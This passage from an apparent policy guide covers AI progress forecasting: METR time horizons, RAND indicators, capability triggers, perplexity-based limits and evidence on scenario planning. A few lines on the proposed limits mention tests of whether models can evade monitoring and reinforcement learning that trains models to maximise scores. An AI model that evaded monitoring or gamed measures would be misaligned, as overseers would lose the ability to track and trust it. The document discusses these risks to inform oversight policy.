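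For a 2024 study, the Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions relevant to the risk of human extinction from AI. The average question due to resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That was a fairly easy comparison, since the platforms' questions weren't written to shed light on extinction. The measure also relies on forecasters knowing how much a future event would change their minds. Even so, the method takes little more than a few interviews and requires experts to say what would prove them wrong.

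### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues choose indicators by asking which dispute about AI each one could help to settle.

| Area | What to watch | The dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that models can't pass from memory | Whether current methods can produce real reasoning or will hit a limit |
| Automation of AI research | The share of research tasks AI does, and whether it opens new lines of research | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
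| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption that goes beyond pilot projects | How long the economy takes to change once AI is capable |
| Investment in computing | The cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring better models | Whether returns diminish at very large scale |
| Sensitive capabilities | Security agencies' tests in areas such as cyberattack and biology | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

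This arrangement helps planners ignore indicators that are relevant only to other people's disputes. The minister mostly needs the economic row, because AI is equally capable in the two fast scenarios and they differ in what employers do with it. The foundation fears harms that could come before wide adoption, so the rows on research and sensitive capabilities are more useful to it.

The table also shows how quickly readings go out of date. It lists frontier models as well below expert level on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath. Elsewhere in the same publication, Sarma and colleagues give a best ARC-AGI-2 score of roughly 85% in February 2026, and models have since nearly solved FrontierMath too. Scores on an older test, MMLU, rose in the same way, from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. Many leading models have since scored in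 the high 80s, so the test is now of little use for comparing them.

### METR's time horizons

METR designed its best-known measure to last longer than an ordinary benchmark. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the curve is:

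chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can replace a programmer for a day.

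In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months and stood at about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about seven weeks of a person's work by late 2028 at the slower rate, and well over a year's work at the faster one.

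Part of the change in the doubling time comes from the choice of tasks and years. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models released since 2023 is 165 days with the older version of the task set and 131 days with the newer one.

Measurement is also becoming harder. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the expanded set was already nearly saturated. When a model passes almost every task, testers learn that its time horizon is long but not how long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for one model ran from five to 66 hours. At the current rate of progress, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year.

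The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to be timed doing them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the current rate, the horizon would pass 32 hours within a month of METR's November report.

Statisticians have examined how much the results depend on METR's methods. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,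 allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. A ministry with a threshold based on the horizon might reach it four months early or late, which matters less than whether the threshold is based on the right measure.

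The critics have a better case here. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can mark all the original tasks, that none involves working with others, and that mistakes on them seldom have consequences. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

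OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That implies a horizon of about three hours or slightly less, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but the gap supports Naam's complaint about extrapolating from benchmarks. It is also a reason for the ministry to use its own office projects as its main indicator and METR's horizon as a supplement. The horizon can show that the pace of progress has changed, but it can't show whether an insurance office is about to shrink.

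### Triggers fixed in advance

Someone who watches an indicator without deciding what to do about it can always wait for one more reading. If people agree in advance on a trigger, a reading that will prompt a specific action, they can settle the argument before they know whom the result will inconvenience. Officials can also draft the law or hire the staff before they need them. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) gives another reason to act early: by the time people rigorously understand a risk from AI, it may already be too high.

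Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. At METR's rate, the best public model would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, though it would fail half the time. An agency that adopted this trigger would need to specify the success rate it requires.

They also warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. As evidence, they point out that past milestones brought no dramatic policy response. This is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems, because nobody had promised a response to those milestones. It shows that governments don't react to milestones without a prior commitment, which is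 a reason to decide on responses beforehand.

Several promises by AI companies were tested in 2026, and in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so the temptation to abandon the promise is greatest when the conditions for pausing are nearly met. A ministry shouldn't base a plan on a commitment that a company can withdraw without penalty.

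Anthropic kept another threshold, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached it. After METR's November report estimated a twofold speedup, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

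Whether it has depends on how one reads the line. If total progress has to double, METR's best estimate meets the threshold. If AI alone has to cause the doubling, the speedup of 1.7 that Lifland and his co-authors calculated falls short. METR's range allows either answer, and outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A better trigger would specify the measure, the allowance for error and an outside judge, and would start the work at 1.5 instead of two.

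### A limit that companies could share

If companies agreed on the same trigger, none would fall behind the others by obeying it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training, where lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

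Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative after benchmarks no longer are, and argues that this one metric largely describes a very wide range of abilities. He acknowledges that the figures depend on the test data (OpenAI's come from its own internal code), that companies test on different data, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The proposal can't yet serve as a trigger because the first limit and the milestone for passing it still have to be agreed.

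Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but argues that this one has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his main example. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same result, 0.904 and 0.902, yet score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a result of 0.876 but scores only 137, so a limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which can train models to maximise scores.

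Other evidence supports his view that perplexity misses some progress. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly available models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. That would still be a large effect. It might give the ministry two more years before the AI that the fast scenario expects in 2029, so the objection is stronger against relying on perplexity alone than against including it.

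Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how far AI speeds up research, and outside auditors stationed at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to help build its successor. This combination is harder to game, but it is also harder to turn into a threshold that everyone can tell has been crossed. One workable compromise would be to let any one of several measures trigger a review, which would then decide whether to pause.

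### How often to review, and who decides

Yearly reviews are too slow for indicators that change this fast. At METR's rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and 1.8-fold in a quarter. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report* had this problem in its first year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added an update between editions because one report a year wasn't enough.

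Very frequent reviews also produce more false alarms. Suppose a ministry checks ten independent indicators every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 87%, and officials who have seen several will stop taking alarms seriously. Before taking expensive measures, the ministry can require two different indicators to agree, or the same one to give the same reading twice.

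A sensible timetable is to check the indicators every quarter, re-estimate the scenarios' probabilities every six months, and rewrite the scenarios once a year. A trigger should start a review immediately. Each quarterly check should also cover whether models are close to the maximum score on any test. If they are, a harder test should be ready before the old one stops distinguishing between models. The labour force survey will stay useful for much longer, so the ministry can keep it unchanged for a decade.

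Plans usually name someone to act, but often give that person too little guidance on how to decide. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested 133 public documents from five Australian universities against 15 scenarios. In 55 of the 75 combinations, the documents didn't lead to a clear decision. In 50 of those, they named a responsible role but didn't explain well enough how to decide. The documents gave a clear route to a decision in 16 of the 25 cases where a student or researcher only used AI for help, but in none of the cases where AI acted on its own. Poudyal did all the scoring alone. The study also covered only published documents, so the universities may cope better in practice. A ministry can still run the same test on its own plan in an afternoon.

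The ministry and the foundation might write down something like this:

| Sign | Who reads it | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete a quarter of the secret office projects by December 2027 | A foreign testing institute, under contract | A vote on early rules within 60 days | The cabinet |
| Advertised junior office jobs stay 20% below their 2026 level for two quarters | The statistics office | The ministry finishes the support scheme | The minister, with money already set aside |
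| The agents' score rises by less than five points during 2028 | The same institute | The foundation moves up to $5 million from the policy team to its reserve | The foundation's director |

The institute is foreign because the ministry's own laboratory won't open until 2031. The people who read the signs don't gain or lose by the result, unlike a company that judges its own progress. The minister can finish the scheme without asking anyone, because at worst it wastes some money. A licensing law restricts other people, so the cabinet must still debate it and parliament must pass it. The deadline prevents ministers from putting off the debate.

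The last row makes the plan less cautious when progress is slow. Plans often lack such a trigger because officials who have built a programme rarely propose conditions for shrinking it. Writing those conditions down now also makes the first two rows easier to defend to people who expect AI to disappoint.

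## Checking whether the exercise changed any decision

By now the ministry and the foundation have paid for three forecasters, a set of scenarios and a list of signs to watch. To find out whether the money was well spent, they have to ask whether the forecasts were accurate, whether people's thinking improved, and whether anyone made a better decision. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others.

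An accurate forecast doesn't help a minister who would have made the same decision without it. Officials can leave a workshop with a more detailed picture of the future and still copy last year's budget. An exercise can also change a decision for the worse. If a vivid story about 2029 persuaded the minister to spend the extra $400 million on the support scheme when the chance of heavy job losses was only 5%, the expected benefit would be only $100 million.

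The outcome also does not show whether the decision was good. If the forecast chance of heavy job losses is 19.5% and a minister decides to wait, seeing those losses later would not prove that waiting was a mistake.

### A short audit

A ministry or funder can check its own exercise in a few hours:

1. Before seeing any forecasts or scenarios, each decision-maker privately writes down the choice they expect to make, the probability they give to the belief that matters most, and a result that would change their mind.
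2. After the exercise, but before discussing it, they write down their choice and probability again.
3. For each change, they name the scenario or number behind it. Someone then takes that item away and asks whether the old choice would return.
4. Someone who didn't run the exercise judges whether the new choice serves the decision-maker's goals better.
5. A year later, the same person checks whether the organisation did what it had decided.

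The record made before the exercise matters most, because people who change their minds often misremember their earlier views. Checking again a year later would reveal a slow response, like the one to Shell's 1972 scenarios.

In the worked example, the audit might produce this:

| | Minister | Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|
| Choice beforehand | Leave existing support alone | $60m for the policy team, $40m for training |
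| Choice afterwards | Do the groundwork in 2027, then decide whether to finish the scheme | $27.8m for the policy team, $50m for training, $22.2m in reserve |
| What the reason for the change was | The groundwork cuts the later wait from two years to one | The slow scenario has a 30% chance |
| Choice without that reason | Leave existing support alone | $35.7m for the policy team, $64.3m for training, no reserve |

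The change in the minister's column came from lead times that any official working on the scheme could have supplied. Raising the forecast chance of fast progress from 25% to 40% would not have altered that change, though a forecast close to zero would have. The forecasts will matter more at the end of 2027, when the minister has to decide whether to finish the scheme.

An exercise that does not change a decision may still have been worthwhile if a different result would have changed it. Decision-makers should therefore write down at the start what result would change their decision. If an organisation only counted changed decisions, its staff would have a reason to recommend changes for their own sake.

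The audit can't rule out other causes, because people also change their minds after an election or a conversation with a colleague. A ministry that makes many similar decisions could better measure the scenarios' effect by giving them to a random half of its teams and an ordinary briefing of the same length to the rest.

### Experiments on scenario planning

Researchers have rarely made comparisons of this kind. Frith and Tapinos (2020) report in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most publications on scenario planning explain how to do it and assert that it works, but few provide robust evidence. Another review, *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, calls the field "Populist Science" because it is useful to practitioners but lacks rigour. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) write in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight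 science* that there are at least 23 ways of building scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them.

The early experiments gave conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident. In 1993 Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities such as profit margins. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less confident. Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in long-range forecasts, such as the murder rate in Chicago, than students who read none. Only the later experiment had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

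In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested the method on people closer to real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and other experts assessed investments in ports, railways and roads over a 30-year horizon. The researchers assigned each expert one scenario at random within each type of organisation. The experts worked on that scenario in the morning and discussed all the scenarios in the afternoon. They answered the same questions before the workshop, after the first scenario and at the end.

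In the workshop at an ocean port, average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1% beforehand to 81.4% at the end, across 285 pairs of judgments. Derbyshire and colleagues also failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in their own experiment. Planners should therefore not rely on scenarios to correct overconfidence.

Many individual judgments did change, including 55% in the first workshop and 69% at the port. These figures count any change in a recommendation or confidence. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed simply because the researchers asked twice.

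The direction of the changes is more informative. When experts at the port changed their view of an investment their group had found useful in its morning scenario, the new view was more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so part of this result may only show that their judgments were consistent with their votes. Even so, it suggests that a minister who reads only the *fast replacement* scenario will probably come to like the support scheme more, which is a good reason to show decision-makers several scenarios before asking what they think.

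Experts who were certain beforehand were about half as likely as the average expert to change their judgment. An exercise is therefore more likely to influence a minister who hasn't yet announced a policy.

The third workshop came closest to testing whether decisions changed. In it, 27 experts said how they would invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, which produced 351 pairs of answers. The share of answers that favoured committing money to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. The 351 pairs are weaker evidence than they might seem, because each expert supplied 13 of them. Participants had also discussed in the afternoon which investments were useful in most scenarios, so they may have guessed which answers the organisers hoped for. The workshop couldn't establish whether the flexible choices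 were better. Flexibility can be wasteful, as it would be if the ministry's groundwork went out of date before anyone used it.

Two laboratory studies provide more direct evidence of better decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, gave 252 graduate management students a decision to make. Those who used scenarios were less swayed by how the problem was worded and made better decisions than students who used traditional planning tools. But Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions. People who have just worked through an elaborate method may rate their decisions too highly.

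In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) avoided that problem with a business game that players could win only by abandoning their old strategy. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had worked very well. The study is the best evidence that scenarios can improve a choice, but a ministry, unlike the game's designers, doesn't know in advance whether it should abandon its present policy.

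Small details of an exercise can change the range of futures people consider. In the experiment reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), participants gave more extreme values when asked for "surprising" outcomes than when asked for "probable" or "plausible" ones. Their answers for "probable" and "plausible" were much the same, so an organiser who asks for plausible futures may get only likely ones. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and students built very different scenarios after receiving real but one-sided views of the business world. Whoever chooses a workshop's background reading therefore has a lot of influence over its results.

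Almost none of this research concerns AI. The experts assessed transport projects, and the students forecast social trends or ran simulated businesses. Scenarios may have more effect on AI policy because few officials hold settled views on it, or less effect because the futures are so unfamiliar.

These experiments also did not test backcasting or imagined hindsight, in which people explain a future event as if it had already happened. RAND's workshop participants did this when they pretended to have written a best-seller about 2045. The ministry could run a simple test by having half its officials work backwards from the opening of a testing laboratory in 2031 while the other half plan forwards from today. Outside experts could then count the necessary steps each group had missed, without knowing which method it had used.

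### What governments and universities have done with AI scenarios

Even good scenarios may not influence anyone. A European Environment Agency review of 52 pieces of research found that they can fail if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of key people or have no place in the organisation's routine. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviews beforehand can help reveal whether an organisation is ready to listen. Warning signs include defending a failing strategy, putting off hard choices and leaving them to somebody else.

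The UK government wants its AI scenarios to be part of that routine. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes departments will use the 2026 set as a shared baseline for long-term planning. The government advises them to ask whether a plan still works in each scenario, where it fails and which changes would help in several. But the article gives no example of a policy that a department changed after testing it against the 2023 set. A department could provide much better evidence that the scenarios affect decisions by publishing one plan that failed in a scenario, along with the amendment it made.

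The OECD reports that its four scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This shows that other experts found the work useful, but not that it changed a decision. For that, an official would have to read the safety report and act differently because of the part that drew on the scenarios. A citation count would record the scenarios' use in the report but not whether an official read it or acted on it.

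Poudyal's August 2026 study went further by testing real university policies against scenarios. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules before judging any case, which made it harder to adjust the standard to fit the results. The universities did best where AI resembled a familiar problem. Four of the five had a clear procedure for a student who had AI do an assignment, but none had a complete procedure for AI that attended a class or appeal on a student's behalf, or even for a student who privately used AI during a lecture.

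The scoring was strict. One missing element could make a whole case count as unclear, and some of those cases needed only a small fix. The study shows which decisions the rules would leave unresolved, but not whether any university has since changed its rules. If the universities amended their rules and repeated the test, the two sets of results would provide the before-and-after record that an audit needs.

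### The dispute over funding

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, argued that the effective altruism community should stop paying for forecasting, calling it a solution in search of a problem. The critic estimated that the community had already spent close to $100 million on it, enough that results should be visible. Animal welfare groups could point to hens that no longer live in cages, and malaria charities to lives saved, but forecasters had no comparable list of better decisions. The critic added that if forecasts were useful, funders would pay teams to forecast important questions instead of paying them to build more platforms. Forecasting is also enjoyable and competitive, so people can easily mistake it for useful work.

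The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the institute's influence is confidential, but that its work had affected AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards. The institute had also advised senior US national security officials, and Coefficient Giving had commissioned research from it to guide grants.

The best public example is the institute's 2022 tournament. Its forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks turned out to have little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Its announcement cites the tournament, and the institute learned that the tournament had helped inspire the call.

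The institute's head also conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress, that the institute had not yet identified whom to trust instead, and that its panels included too few people who expect dramatic change. The head was unsure whether forecasting would have enough impact in future, but thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure, than with charities that can count the lives they save.

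Others in the discussion asked for more than evidence of influence. One argued that AI companies would probably have written much the same policies without the institute. Another pointed out that a forecast can inform a policy and still make it worse. These objections correspond to the third and fourth steps of the audit. The benchmark example only partly answers them, because a call for proposals that the tournament "partially inspired" might have appeared anyway, perhaps a few months later.

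The critic is right that organisations receiving the money should supply the evidence. But forecasts could repay $100 million without producing anything as visible as an empty cage. Making $5 billion of spending 2% more effective would be enough, and governments and foundations are likely to spend more than that on AI. An economist who works on another forecasting platform suggested checking such claims by finding out how much of an organisation's spending passes through teams that use forecasts, then estimating how far the forecasts changed what those teams did.

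Confidentiality makes this harder but not impossible. The institute's funders already see and assess details of its private work. An independent reviewer could interview the decision-makers and publish only a judgment of how much the exercise had changed their decisions. That would be more convincing than an assessment by the funders or by people whose salaries depend on the work.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, it had planned grants of about $8 million to $10 million, but on 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for transformative AI, and its own grantmakers use forecasts to test their judgment about grants.

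Coefficient Giving has given no public reason for the closure, so neither side can fairly treat it as a judgment on forecasting. Moving forecasting grants into an AI fund could mean that it values forecasting less, or that it wants forecasters to work more closely with the people who use their results. In the request for proposals, it had already asked for forecasts that guide action. As a counterexample, it described a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, which would not lead most organisations to do anything differently.

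### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect people who never commissioned it. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up, while forecasts of slow progress may discourage investment or make governments complacent. A prediction that a rival is close to a breakthrough could start a race that brings the breakthrough forward, or frighten governments into regulation that delays it.

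Moore's Law is the standard example of a forecast that helped make itself come true. It began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip companies then planned their research around it, because they expected to lose to rivals if they fell behind the predicted pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Shared expectations about AI could similarly help governments and researchers coordinate work on safety.

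Moore's Law doesn't show how strongly public forecasts affect AI. The leading companies can see their own unreleased models, so they are probably less influenced by the median public forecast than ministers or students choosing a career are. Suppose the chance of fast progress equals 20% plus a fifth of the published forecast. A forecast of 25% would then be correct, but a forecast of 40% would raise the chance only to 28%, so it would affect the outcome and still be too high.

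Warnings can have the opposite effect, making the predicted event less likely. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 30% chance if nobody responds, and the government's response lowers that chance by half of whatever figure forecasters publish. If they publish 30%, the chance falls to 15%. The forecasters will look alarmist and may get a poor accuracy score, although they have halved the danger. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 20%, because the response then lowers the chance from 30% to 20%.

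This makes it harder to judge forecasters by accuracy alone. Forecasters can reduce the problem by publishing both the 30% chance if nobody acts and the 20% chance after the likely response. The AI Futures Project provides something like the first figure when it states that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Forecasters shouldn't inflate a figure to provoke a response, because officials who discover this will discount later warnings.

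The ministry's forecasts are unlikely to affect the global pace of AI, but they could change how people in the country act. If the ministry published its forecast of a 19.5% chance of heavy job losses, unions might fight harder to keep the rule that a person must approve AI's decisions, which would make *fast replacement* less likely. Employers might instead cut junior hiring early to get ahead of their competitors, which would bring some of the losses forward.

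Keeping the figure secret would prevent both reactions, but it would also stop outsiders from finding mistakes and leave workers less time to prepare. The ministry should therefore publish its forecasts with their dates and assumptions, and say which decisions they are meant to inform. But it should keep secret the office projects used to test AI agents, since developers could train their models on them. When it updates a forecast, it should ask how much of the change came from people reacting to the previous one.
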